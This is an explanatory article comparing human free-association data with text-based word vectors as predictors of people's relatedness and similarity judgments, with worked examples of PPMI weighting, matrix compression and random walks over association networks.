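# What human free association data captures about meaning that corpus statistics miss

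## Free association norms, word vectors and the judgments used to test them

In a free association task, a person reads a word, called the cue, and writes down whatever words it brings to mind, called responses. Francis Galton devised the task in 1879. Researchers compile free association norms by giving the same cues to a large group of people and counting how often each response occurs.

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word, with closeness between vectors representing closeness in meaning. Programs compute most word vectors from a corpus, a large body of writing or transcribed speech, using which words occur near each other. Free association norms also yield vectors, because the counts of all the responses to a cue form a list of numbers.

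De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016) compared the two kinds of vector in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*. They built the text vectors from 2.16 billion words of film subtitles, fiction, journalism, conversation and web pages, a mixture meant to resemble the language a person encounters in a lifetime. They built the association vectors from about 260 usable responses per word. On most of their tests, the association vectors nevertheless came closer to people's judgments of how related or similar two words are.

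Comparing 260 responses with 2.16 billion words overstates the difference in size, because the first figure is for one cue word and the second is for the whole corpus. The responses to all of the roughly 10,000 cues total about 2.7 million, so the corpus is still roughly 800 times larger, and the researchers kept only words that occurred in it at least 300 times. If people's associations merely reflected which words occur together in speech and writing, one might have expected the corpus to do better, since a few hundred responses would be a small, noisy sample of what it records in full.

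### The task and why three responses matter

The responses in that study came from Small World of Words (SWOW), a volunteer project that began in Dutch in 2003 and now collects associations online in 20 languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) shows a trial from the German site. The instructions are to give the first three words that come to mind. The cue *Kälte* (cold) appears at the top of the screen, above three boxes. The participant has typed *Nässe* (wetness) and *Winter*, which stay visible in grey, and has one box left to fill. One button is for people who do not know the cue, and another is for people who have no more answers. Each participant responds to 14 to 18 cues.

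A free association task allows any kind of answer, such as a property of the thing named, a place where it is found, an opposite, a feeling or a film title.

In older collections, people gave a single response to each word. Most people answer *rain* to *umbrella*, so these collections missed whatever else they connect with umbrellas. In the English SWOW data, *beer* makes up 85% of first responses to *brewery*. De Deyne, Navarro and Storms (2012), in *Better explanations of lexical and semantic cognition*, point out that single-response counts are reliable only for very strong associates. In their Dutch data, second and third responses were more varied than first ones.

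The weak links matter because much of the information in association data is indirect. Few people may respond to *blood* with *accident*, but both cues bring up *red*, *wound* and *hurt*, and this overlap shows how the two are connected. A table with only the most common answers will often miss it.

When people are asked for three responses to a cue, they may respond to their own previous answer instead of the cue. For example, a participant who has just written *moon* in response to *sun* is more likely to write *star* next. De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The "Small World of Words" English word association norms*, tested for such chains across the whole English collection and found strong evidence of them in about 1% of the combinations of cue, first response and second response, and moderate evidence in another 19%. They warn that many of the moderate cases may reflect the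 greater variety of second responses. A chained answer is usually still related to the cue, as *star* is to *sun*, so chaining probably does little damage to the data.

### The English collections

Three collections supply nearly all the English data. The oldest is the *Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus* (Kiss, Armstrong and colleagues, 1973). Its compilers started with a small set of cues and used the responses as new cues, repeating this about three times. The second oldest, and for a long time the standard, is *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, by Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber. They began in 1973 because their memory experiments required them to know how strongly two words were connected before participants arrived. They tallied responses by hand until the mid-1980s, and lost track of their piles of paper so often that they accidentally collected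 responses to over 300 words twice. The duplicates prompted a study of how reliable the norms were.

| Collection | Years | Cues | People per cue | Responses per person | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus | 1968–1971 | 8,400 | 100 | 1 | Mostly British undergraduates aged 17 to 22 |
| University of South Florida norms | from 1973 | 5,019 | about 149 | 1 | More than 6,000 people, mainly students |
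| SWOW English | 2011–2018 | 12,217 | 100 | 3 | 83,863 online volunteers |

The SWOW figures describe the data left after cleaning. The project started with 88,722 volunteers and dropped people who typed phrases, repeated themselves, gave too few recognisable English words or did not know most of their cues. The total of 3,665,100 responses is exactly 300 per cue, so it includes blanks. People left the second box empty 4.3% of the time and the third 9.2%. Small World of Words' *Research resources* page also lists finished data sets for five other languages, ranging from 1,000 cues in Slovenian to 12,571 in Dutch.

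The norms average the responses of whoever took part, so they depend on the makeup of the sample. Of the English volunteers, 62% were women and the average age was 36. About half were native speakers of American English, and roughly a fifth were not native English speakers. Of those whose education was recorded, 81% had at least a bachelor's degree. Aeschbach and colleagues report a similar skew in the German sample, where 71% of participants were women and 65% of those who gave their education had a higher education degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany.

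Such differences show up in the responses. Nelson and colleagues found that their Florida students answered *apple* mostly with *red* and *orange*, and seldom with *tree* or *pie*. Some of the students had never seen an apple tree. Norms should therefore predict judgments best when the same sort of people supplied both, as De Deyne and colleagues also expect. But corpora also come from particular groups, such as journalists and scriptwriters, who are no more representative of speakers in general than SWOW's volunteers are.

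### Vectors from text

The idea behind text-based vectors dates from the 1950s, when the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word *ongchoi* in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. Someone who has never seen the word might read that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that people eat with salty sauces. That reader will guess correctly, without a definition or picture, that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard.

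The simplest way to build a word vector is to count neighbouring words. For each word, a program records how often every other word in the corpus appears within, say, four words on either side. In Wikipedia, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, which gives *cherry* the very short vector (442, 8, 2). The same three words give (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*.

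To compare two vectors v and w, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator is large when both words have high counts in the same positions. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words from scoring higher merely because their counts are larger. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The cosine is .996 for *digital* and *information* and .018 for *cherry* and *information*. The same formula works for association-based vectors, although researchers usually reweight the raw counts first and sometimes add indirect links.

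Raw counts give vectors with tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method developed at Google that uses prediction instead of counting and needs only a few hundred numbers per word. Its continuous bag-of-words version predicts a word from the words around it, in the original work four before and four after. The skip-gram version predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

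Jurafsky and Martin explain the form of skip-gram that later became usual with the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam". Every word in the vocabulary starts with random numbers. When the program reaches *apricot*, it treats *jam* as a true neighbour and draws a few other words at random, such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, as false ones. It then estimates the probability that a candidate is a true neighbour as

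1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

where w is the vector for *apricot*, c is the vector for the candidate, and c · w is the same sum of products as in the top line of the cosine. The program changes the numbers slightly so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, and moves on to the next word. After billions of such steps, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. Nobody wants the predictions for their own sake. Once training ends, the researcher keeps the vectors.

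The method was simple, and Mikolov and colleagues could train good vectors on 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Two other widely used methods followed. GloVe works from co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus, and fastText extends word2vec with vectors for fragments of words so that it can handle rare and unknown words.

How much text counts as "nearby" affects which kinds of words end up close together. With a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter novels, are other fictional schools. With a window of five, they are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, characters in the same novels.

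All of these methods give each word one fixed vector, so *mouse* the rodent and *mouse* the computer device share the same one. Large language models instead compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word in its sentence, and they have replaced fixed vectors in most uses. Word2vec and its relatives are now used mainly as research tools and baselines. Aeschbach and colleagues, for instance, still test German associations against fastText, but they also use BGE-M3, a newer model that takes context into account. Showing that associations outperform word2vec, a method from 2013, doesn't establish how much a better method could learn from the same text.

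### The judgments that vectors have to predict

The most common test is a list of word pairs with ratings. Participants rate how close in meaning the two words in each pair are, and the researcher averages their ratings. The meaning of "close" depends on the instructions. Relatedness covers any connection in meaning, so *coffee* and *cup* are highly related even though one is a drink and the other a manufactured object. Strict similarity means being alike in kind, as *cup* and *mug* are. In most collections of pairs, participants rate relatedness. For SimLex-999, a set of 999 pairs, they were asked to ignore mere connection and rate strict similarity from 0 to 10. *Vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, while *muscle* and *bone*, which are closely related, score only 3.65.

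Nelson and colleagues observe that when people rate isolated pairs of words, they are likely to give a moderately related pair a lower number if the rest of the list consists of highly related pairs. Choosing among three words avoids some of this problem, because each word supplies a context for the other two. De Deyne and colleagues showed 40 native speakers 100 sets of three nouns, such as *branch*, *rocket* and *sheet*, and asked which two were the most related. They drew the nouns largely at random but matched them roughly for frequency and concreteness, so that people couldn't answer simply by pairing the two abstract words or the two common ones. The test is hard because most of the pairs are only faintly related.

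Word ratings concern one word at a time. In one study, the Medical College of Wisconsin asks people to rate how relevant colour is to a word's meaning on a scale from 0 to 6, and suggests a 5 or 6 for *strawberry*. Other ratings measure feeling, usually on the scales of valence (how pleasant the thing is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). *Courageous* scores 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4 on these, and *heartbreak* 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. With no pair of vectors to compare, researchers fit a probe, a simple regression that estimates the rating from the numbers in a word's vector. Aeschbach and colleagues fitted theirs on 80% of the words and scored it on the remaining 20%, which guards against rewarding a probe that has only memorised its examples.

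### Correlation and its ceiling

Studies report agreement between a model and people as a correlation, which is 1 when the two agree perfectly, 0 when the model's scores don't help predict the human ones, and negative when high model scores go with low human ones. De Deyne and colleagues use a version that compares only rank order, so it is high when the pairs that people rate higher also tend to have higher cosines, whatever the size of the gaps between them. For word ratings, researchers often report the share of variance explained instead. For a simple straight-line prediction, this is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of .80 corresponds to 64%.

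No model can be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages contain noise. If a second group of people rated the same pairs, their averages would differ somewhat from the first group's, and the correlation between the two sets of averages measures their reliability. Under the usual statistical assumptions, even a model that matched the true averages exactly would correlate with the observed ones only at the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of .81, the ceiling is .90. The same score can therefore be close to the ceiling on one set of judgments and well below it on another. De Deyne and colleagues note that ratings of similarity tend to be less reliable than ratings of relatedness, which may explain some of the trouble models have with strict similarity.

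Small differences between models on small test sets deserve little weight, because correlations over few pairs are imprecise. One of the classic sets has 65 pairs, of which 52 were usable in the 2016 comparison. A correlation of .80 over 52 pairs is compatible with a true value from about .67 to .88. Over the 2,611 usable pairs of the largest set, the range narrows to between .79 and .81.

### Public language and language in the head

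De Deyne and colleagues explain their result with a distinction they take from the linguist John Taylor, between external language, which is everything the members of a speech community say and write, and internal language, which is the body of knowledge in a speaker's brain. A corpus is a sample of external language. People produced it to communicate, so they had no reason to spell out everything they know about the things they mention. On this view, free associations come closer to internal language.

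If that is right, it is less surprising that so few responses are enough. Each one comes from an adult who has spent decades hearing and reading words, and also seeing, handling, liking and fearing the things those words stand for. A few hundred responses can draw on all of that experience without anyone having to enter it into the computer.

Still, the task shapes the responses people type. The Florida researchers asked for a word "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue, whereas the SWOW researchers ask for whatever comes to mind, and their participants give more names of people, books and films. It is also unclear how much credit the associations deserve for predicting human judgments, since both come from people. De Deyne and colleagues call their own result unsurprising in that respect.

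## How association counts are turned into a model of word meaning

Researchers process free associations before using them to make predictions, because the raw responses rarely give the best results. They count the responses, reduce the weight of answers that people give to almost every cue word, and often estimate connections that no participant typed. How much credit the associations deserve for the predictions therefore depends partly on this processing.

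### Counting and weighting the responses

The count matrix has a row for each cue and a column for each response, and each cell holds the number of times people gave that response to that cue. The matrix for Aeschbach and colleagues' German data has 5,877 rows and 85,227 columns. For their 2016 study, De Deyne and colleagues dropped every response that was not also a cue, which left 84% of the responses in a square table of 10,014 words. A row in this table has entries for 92 words on average, ranging from 12 for *done* to 169 for *control*, so more than 99% of the cells are empty.

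The number of people who answered one word with another is a poor measure of relatedness because it is zero for most pairs. The psychologist James Deese complained in 1965 that research on associations had centred on the uninteresting problem of "what follows what". Comparing two words' whole rows in the table with the cosine also picks up indirect links, like the one between *blood* and *accident*.

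Researchers usually reweight the counts before taking the cosine. *Money*, *food* and *water* are the three most frequent responses in English, so two cues that both elicit *money* may have little else in common. Positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI, compares how often people give a response to one cue with how often they give it in general:

PPMI = max(0, log₂[p(response | cue) / p(response)])

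Here p(response | cue) is the response's share of the answers to that cue, and p(response) is its average share over all cues. In an invented example, 300 answers to *tiger* include 24 of *stripes*, 24 of *animal* and one of *money*. *Stripes* and *animal* each have a share of .08. If the average share of *stripes* over all cues is .0005, its ratio is 160 and its PPMI is 7.3. *Animal* is more common overall, with an average share of .005, so its ratio is 16 and its PPMI is 4. *Money* also averages .005 but makes up only .0033 of the answers to *tiger*, so its ratio is below 1. The logarithm is therefore negative, and the formula replaces it with 0.

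PPMI overrates rare responses. If one person gives an answer to one of 10,000 cues and it never occurs again, its share for that cue is 10,000 times its average share across all cues. Its PPMI is then 13.3, far above that of *stripes*. De Deyne and colleagues found that 57% of the distinct responses in the English norms occurred only once, although these made up just 2.3% of all responses. In 2016 the researchers corrected their corpus counts for rare words but not their association counts, reasoning that rare words cause less trouble in association data. Dropping responses that are not cues also removes most one-off answers.

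### Compressing the table

Even after weighting, two cues with no response in common have a cosine of 0, however obvious their connection. Singular value decomposition is one way to address this. It rewrites the table M as a product of three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ. The rows of U describe the cues, the rows of V describe the responses, and Σ holds numbers that measure how much each dimension contributes. Aeschbach and colleagues kept the 300 dimensions that contribute most. This gives the closest approximation to the full table possible with 300 dimensions, and each cue now has a vector of 300 numbers instead of 85,227.

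An invented table shows how this produces new links. In it, *pond* elicits only *water*, *yacht* only *boat*, and *lake* both, so their rows for (*water*, *boat*) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). *Pond* and *yacht* at first have a cosine of 0. The best approximation with a single dimension changes both their rows to (½, ½) and leaves *lake* at (1, 1). *Pond* now has half a count for *boat*, a response nobody gave to it, because *lake* elicits both responses. One dimension is far too few, since it makes all three cues point in the same direction. With 300 dimensions the effect is milder, and only patterns that recur across many cues have much influence.

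### Following chains of associations

The other method, the random walk, follows chains of associations from word to word. It goes back to a 1975 theory by Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus, in which thinking of one word activates its neighbours in memory, then their neighbours, with the activation weakening at each step. Psychologists dispute whether people retrieve words by a random walk, but the calculation can be useful even if they don't.

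The method starts by dividing each row of the square table by its total, which gives a matrix P of proportions whose rows each sum to 1. The entry of P for *tiger* and *stripes* is the probability of moving from *tiger* to *stripes* in one step, if each step follows a randomly chosen response. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, because the entry of P² for *tiger* and *zebra* adds up the probabilities of every route through one intermediate word. P³ gives the probabilities for three steps, and so on.

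Longer chains should count for less, so each step multiplies the weight by a decay α between 0 and 1. Adding up chains of every length gives

G = I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the chain of length zero that stays at the starting word. Nobody has to add infinitely many terms. Multiplying both sides by αP gives αP + α²P² + α³P³ + …, which is G without its first term. Hence αPG = G − I, which rearranges to (I − αP)G = I, and so

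G = (I − αP)⁻¹

The sum is finite because the weights α, α², α³ and so on shrink towards zero. Each row of G adds up to 1/(1 − α).

A network of four words is small enough to work through. *Tiger* leads only to *stripes*, and *horse* only to *zebra*. The other two words each split their responses evenly:

| Cue | tiger | stripes | zebra | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stripes | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
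| zebra | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Tiger* and *horse* share no response, so the cosine of their rows is 0. Now set α to 0.75 and start at *tiger*. The chain of length zero gives *tiger* a weight of 1. One step gives *stripes* 0.75. Two steps have a total weight of 0.75² = 0.56, half of which goes back to *tiger* and half on to *zebra*. The walk first reaches *horse* after three steps, with a weight of 0.11, and longer chains that double back on themselves bring this up to 0.28. The complete row for *tiger* is about (1.54, 1.43, 0.75, 0.28). The network is symmetrical, so the row for *horse* has the same numbers in reverse order. Their cosine is

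(2 × 1.54 × 0.28 + 2 × 1.43 × 0.75) / (1.54² + 1.43² + 0.75² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.59

Compressing this table to two dimensions with singular value decomposition would have left the cosine at 0, because the decomposition doesn't use the fact that the *stripes* column and the *stripes* row belong to the same word. The walk depends on that fact, so unlike compression it needs a square table.

The choice of α matters a good deal in a network this small. With a decay of 0.5, the cosine of *tiger* and *horse* would be only 0.18. *Structure at every scale* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2016) used the walk to explain how people judge the similarity of apparently unrelated things. Later studies have kept its decay of 0.75, at which chains of two or more steps account for 56% of the total weight.

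Published versions combine the walk with PPMI. A walk tends to end up at well-connected words such as *money* wherever it starts, and PPMI corrects for this. PPMI also sets to zero every link that is no stronger than the word's general popularity would predict. This thins out the result, since G has no empty cells when every word in the network can eventually reach every other. In the 2016 study, De Deyne and colleagues ran the walk on the plain proportions and applied PPMI afterwards. In the 2019 study they applied it before and after, so it also affected which links the walk followed, and the German team did the same. The two sets of scores don't show which order is better, because the tests and the type of correlation also changed.

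With real data, the walk adds many plausible links. *Tiger* had 92 different responses in the 2016 data, and the walk added nearly 559 more. The strongest additions included *zebra*, *cheetah*, *claws*, *cougar* and *carnivore*, which no one had given as responses.

### What each step adds

Both English studies compared vectors built from only people's first responses with vectors built from all three responses, and tested them on ratings of relatedness and similarity. The figures are average correlations with human judgments.

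| Study | Method | First response only | All three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Deyne and colleagues, 2016 | PPMI | .67 | .78 |
| | Walk, then PPMI | .78 | .82 |
| De Deyne and colleagues, 2019 | Plain proportions | .53 | .63 |
| | PPMI | .68 | .77 |
| | PPMI, walk, PPMI | .79 | .81 |

Two extra responses help the simpler methods a lot and the walk only a little, which suggests that the walk already recovers much of what the extra responses supply. For example, if a participant gives only *stripes* for *tiger*, the walk can still reach *zebra* because somebody else will have given *zebra* for *stripes*.

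Three responses per person also mean three times as much data, so the improvement might come from quantity alone. In the 2019 study, adding the University of South Florida responses to the first responses from SWOW at least doubled the number of first responses and, with PPMI, raised the correlation from .65 to .70. All three SWOW responses reached .75 on the same word pairs. The combined set was still smaller than the full SWOW set, and it mixed two groups of people who had followed different instructions, but the gap suggests that second and third responses help partly because they differ from first ones.

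Aeschbach and colleagues tested four versions on six sets of German ratings. PPMI followed by compression did best, with an average correlation of .73, and the walk averaged .71. The average over all four versions was .66, which means that raw counts and PPMI alone averaged about .60, with raw counts lower. Compression may have done slightly better than the walk because of the size of the German data set. Only 67% of the German responses are also cues, compared with 87% in English, so the walk could not use a third of the data.

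### Data or inference?

Judging by the 2019 figures, processing matters more than the number of responses. Plain proportions of first responses give a correlation of .53. Collecting two more responses adds .10, while PPMI adds .15 and PPMI with the walk adds .26. Applied to the old Edinburgh norms, which have only single responses, the walk gives a correlation of .73, compared with .58 for plain proportions of all three SWOW responses on the same pairs. But processing adds no information. Every number in G comes from the counts, so the walk can only bring out connections already in people's responses.

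The walk doesn't always improve the correlation. In 2016 it helped most with the sets of three largely unrelated nouns, raising the correlation from .62 to .74, but on SimLex-999, the test of strict similarity, the correlation fell from .70 to .68. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2018), in *Learning word meaning with little means*, studied when indirect links help. They asked Dutch speakers to name things of the same kind as a cue, such as other mammals similar to a tiger. Most people could think of only a few, and the resulting networks had about seven links per word. The cosines from these networks correlated .50 with separate ratings of how similar the members of each category were, and the walk raised this to .71. In a second task, people picked the six most similar items from a list of 30, and the walk did better with their first picks alone than the plain cosine did with all six.

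The researchers then took the much larger Dutch SWOW network and removed every link that had also come up in the naming task. That left mostly links between things of different kinds, such as an animal and its markings. On this network, the walk slightly lowered the correlation, from .61 to .57. This may be partly because a network with dozens of links per word leaves nothing to infer. The kind of link seems to matter too, since the walk still didn't help after the researchers discarded two thirds of the responses. A walk from *sparrow* through *feathers* can reach every bird, so it doesn't help identify which birds are most like sparrows.

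The walk also works on networks built from text. In *Modeling the Structure and Dynamics of Semantic Processing*, Rotaru, Vigliocco and Frank (2018) built networks from word vectors based on 87 million words of written British English. They linked words in proportion to their cosines and let activation spread for up to five steps, with each word keeping a third of its activation and passing on the rest. Adding the spread activation to the original cosines improved the fit to most of the relatedness and similarity ratings they tried, with each of three kinds of text vector. They measured this fit using regressions with extra predictors, scored on the same ratings the regressions had been fitted to. The results therefore show that indirect links in text carry useful information, but not that a walk could replace the cosine.

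In the 2016 comparison, the researchers processed the text and association data similarly. Corpus counts with PPMI had an average correlation of .67, and word2vec, which some computer scientists regard as a form of matrix compression, reached .69. First responses with PPMI and no inferred links also averaged .67, so they had no advantage over text. Using all three responses raised the average to .78, still without inferred links.

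## Predicting how related or similar people find two words

An average over several tests can hide differences between them, because people aren't asked the same thing in every test. In WordSim-353, a 2001 list of 353 word pairs that became the most widely used test of this kind, *coffee* and *cup* score 6.8 out of 10, higher than *car* and *train*. Yet cars and trains are more similar, since both have wheels and windows and carry people, while coffee and cups share little except being physical things.

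Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, traced such scores to the instructions. WordSim-353 participants gave a "similarity score", but the instructions defined 0 as totally unrelated and 10 as very closely related, so people rated relatedness. The instructions also said to count opposites as similar. SimLex-999 was meant to remove the ambiguity by introducing similarity through examples instead of a definition. *Cup* and *mug* are synonyms, *frog* and *toad* are nearly synonyms, and *car* and *crash* are merely related. Before starting, participants had to pick the most similar of three pairs, such as *bread* and *butter*, *bread* and *toast*, and *stale* and *bread*. About 50 native speakers then rated each pair on a slider from 0 to 6, and the published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

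To check that the instructions made the difference, Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex rules. The average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated .73 with the old ones for pairs that other researchers had classed as similar, but only .38 for pairs classed as merely related. This suggests that people can distinguish similarity from relatedness when asked to.

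Opposites are an especially awkward case. *Hot* and *cold* are both temperatures, apply to the same things and readily bring each other to mind, but they differ in the respect that matters most. A model that places them close together does well under the WordSim-353 rule but badly under the SimLex rules. In SimLex, *smart* and *dumb* score only 0.60 and *leave* and *enter* 1.38, although both are among the 100 most strongly associated of its 999 pairs.

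The other common tests mostly concern relatedness. MEN has 3,000 pairs, mainly of concrete words because they come from a collection of labelled images. Raters compared each pair with 50 others, and a pair's score is the number of times they judged it more related. The 65 pairs that Rubenstein and Goodenough published in 1965 have ratings of "similarity of meaning", but the dissimilar pairs are also unrelated, so a model that captures only relatedness can still do well. The same is true of the half of WordSim-353 that researchers use as a similarity test, which combines similar pairs with unrelated ones. SimLex-999 is the only one of these tests with many pairs that are strongly related but dissimilar.

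### The 2016 comparison

De Deyne and colleagues compared their corpus with the responses to 10,021 cues on eight tests, using two models for each source. The corpus models were neighbour counts with PPMI and word2vec, and the association models were response counts with PPMI and the random walk. They tried the text models with windows of 2 to 10 words, and word2vec with vectors of 100 to 500 numbers, and reported the settings that best fitted the human judgments. This tuning favoured the text models, because the association counts had no settings to adjust and the walk kept its usual decay.

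The table gives rank correlations with human judgments.

| Test | Judgment | Pairs used | Text counts | word2vec | Association counts | Association walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, related half | Relatedness | 207 of 252 | .67 | .70 | .77 | .82 |
| WordSim-353, similar half | Relatedness | 175 of 203 | .74 | .79 | .84 | .87 |
| MTURK-771 | Relatedness | 678 of 771 | .67 | .71 | .81 | .83 |
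| MEN | Relatedness | 2,611 of 3,000 | .75 | .79 | .85 | .87 |
| Radinsky2011 | Relatedness | 137 of 287 | .75 | .78 | .74 | .79 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough | Similarity of meaning | 52 of 65 | .78 | .83 | .93 | .95 |
| SimLex-999 | Strict similarity | 927 of 998 | .37 | .43 | .70 | .68 |
| Remote triads | Most related of three pairs | 300 of 300 | .65 | .52 | .62 | .74 |
| Average | | | .67 | .69 | .78 | .82 |

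The walk beats word2vec on every test, but the gap varies widely. SimLex-999 and the remote triads, with gaps of .25 and .22, account for nearly half of the total advantage. The gap averages .09 on the other six tests, including .08 on MEN, the largest and most precise test.

On Radinsky2011 there is practically no gap, and the plain association counts do slightly worse than either text model. Fewer than half of its pairs were usable, and with 137 pairs a correlation of .79 is compatible with a true value from about .72 to .85. So although the result doesn't show an advantage, one like that on MEN could have gone unnoticed.

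Association data also covers fewer words than the corpus, a practical weakness that the correlations don't reflect. The researchers' corpus supplied vectors for 65,632 words, while the associations supplied them for 10,014. The researchers could only use pairs whose words occurred both in the corpus and among the cues, which excluded about one pair in seven. Adding a word to the association model means asking 100 more people about it, whereas a text model needs only enough sentences that contain it.

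To check whether their corpus was too small or otherwise unsuitable, De Deyne and colleagues ran the same tests on vectors that other teams had published. Vectors that another team had trained on film subtitles averaged .69, the same as their own word2vec model. GloVe vectors averaged .64 when trained on 6 billion words and .70 when trained on 840 billion, a gain of .06 from 140 times as much text, or about seven doublings. At the same gain per doubling, matching the walk's .82 would take another 14 doublings, or more than 10,000 times as much text again. This projection is crude, since the corpora probably differed in more than size, but it suggests that more text alone would not have closed the gap for GloVe.

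The amount of text also matters because some psychologists had proposed word2vec as a model of how people learn what words mean. De Deyne and colleagues object that such a model should learn from about as much language as a young adult has experienced. In their view, a model that needs billions of words and still predicts people's judgments less well than a table of associations is weak evidence about human learning. This objection doesn't apply to the use of text-based vectors as a practical tool.

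### Why associations do well on strict similarity

The largest gap is on the test of similarity, where one might have expected associations to fail. People answer *coffee* with *cup*, so vectors made from their answers could be expected to place the two words much too close together. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, warn against treating related words as similar in this way. Someone who mixes up SUVs and minivans can usually still be understood, but someone who mixes up SUVs and wheels doesn't know what at least one of the words means.

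In a table of association counts, only responses that both words elicit can raise the cosine between their rows. A direct link between the words contributes nothing. For example, people who answer *coffee* with *cup* add to the *cup* column of the *coffee* row. The cosine multiplies that entry by the one in the *cup* row, which is zero because people don't answer a word with itself. *Cup* and *mug* probably share many responses, such as *drink*, *tea* and *handle*, while many of the responses to *coffee*, such as *bean* or *caffeine*, would make no sense for *cup*.

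The random walk does count direct links, because the chain of length zero gives each word an entry in its own column. Suppose that 30% of the answers to each of two words are the other word, and that the remaining answers are spread thinly over words they don't share. The plain cosine is 0. With a decay of 0.75 and chains of at most one step, each row has a 1 in its own column and 0.225 in the other's. Leaving PPMI aside, the cosine is then about

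(2 × 0.225) / (1 + 0.225²) ≈ 0.43

This may help explain why the walk, which improved the results on every other test, slightly lowered the correlation on SimLex-999.

People also often answer a cue with something of the same kind. Hill and colleagues took about 72,000 cue–response pairs from the University of South Florida norms and looked up how close the two words are in WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. The more people gave a response, the closer it tended to be to the cue in WordNet, with a rank correlation of .65. The pairs include synonyms such as *deodorant* and *antiperspirant* and members of one category such as *cat* and *dog*. Two cues of the same kind will therefore tend to share responses of that kind. Many responses are not of the same kind as the cue. For example, 42% of participants answered *refrigerator* with *food*, and a few answered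 *wiggle* with *giggle*, which only rhymes. In more than a tenth of the pairs, the two words were far apart in WordNet.

Words that often occur together in text share some neighbours simply because they occur in the same sentences, which makes their vectors more alike. In "pour a hot cup of coffee", for example, *pour* and *hot* are neighbours of both *cup* and *coffee*. Free association tasks avoid this source of confusion because each cue appears alone.

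Some of the results in *SimLex-999* fit this explanation. All the text models that Hill and colleagues tested did worse on the most strongly associated third of the pairs than on the whole list. A version of word2vec that learned from grammatical relations, such as a verb and its object, did better than the ordinary version trained on the same corpus, and the gain was comparatively large on the strongly associated pairs. But reducing word2vec's window from ten words to two made almost no difference. It should have helped, because two words in the same sentence have fewer neighbours in common when the window is narrower, so shared sentences are probably only part of the problem.

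Better text models make fewer of these mistakes. Lake and Murphy found that the words closest to *dog* in latent semantic analysis, a text method from the 1990s, included *barked*, *leash* and *kennel*. In fastText vectors trained on 630 billion words, the closest were *puppy*, *canine*, *pet*, *beagle*, *cat* and similar words. Word2vec's .43 on SimLex-999 may therefore understate how well text models can do. The score is not peculiar to one corpus, since Hill and colleagues got .41 with word2vec trained on about a billion words of Wikipedia.

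Even associations are far from a perfect guide to strict similarity. On SimLex-999, the association vectors correlate with average human ratings at .68 and .70, well below the ceiling of about .99 for predicting the average of at least 36 people. This gap remains even though Hill and colleagues drew 900 of the 999 pairs from association norms. Researchers often use the agreement between raters as the ceiling instead, which would mean the association vectors have reached it, but that figure, .67 on average, measures how well two individuals agree, not how well a model can predict the group's average.

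Unreliable ratings can't explain the low scores either. The raters of WordSim-353 agreed with each other at only .61, yet the text models did much better on that dataset. Opposites are a more plausible cause. *Hot* and *cold* probably share many responses, such as *weather* and *water*, and a table of counts doesn't mark them as opposites. Text-based vectors have the same weakness, since both words occur in similar sentences.

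Lake and Murphy conclude more generally that a model can capture associations without capturing meaning. Knowing that *cat* goes with *meow*, *tuna*, *whiskers* and *bowl* doesn't tell anyone what a cat looks like or which things to call cats. That is certainly true of any one of these associations. But a complete set of responses is more specific, because few things other than cats would bring to mind *meow*, *whiskers* and *tuna* together. Two words that elicit nearly the same set are likely to mean similar things, which the SimLex-999 result supports. However, the counts don't record how a response relates to its cue, so *whiskers* (a part of the cat) and *bowl* (something near it) are the same kind of entry.

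### Words with almost no connection

The remote triads instead test weakly related words. Participants saw three nouns, such as *cloud*, *tennis* and *surgeon*, and chose the most related pair. Each triad gives three data points, the shares of participants who chose each pair. The researchers put each model's three cosines on a common scale and correlated them with these shares.

Such words should have few responses or neighbours in common, so De Deyne and colleagues expected plain counts to struggle and the methods that infer further links, word2vec and the random walk, to do better. The random walk did, scoring .74, but word2vec scored .52, well below the .65 for plain text counts. The researchers call this surprising and take it as a reason to doubt that word2vec learns the way people do.

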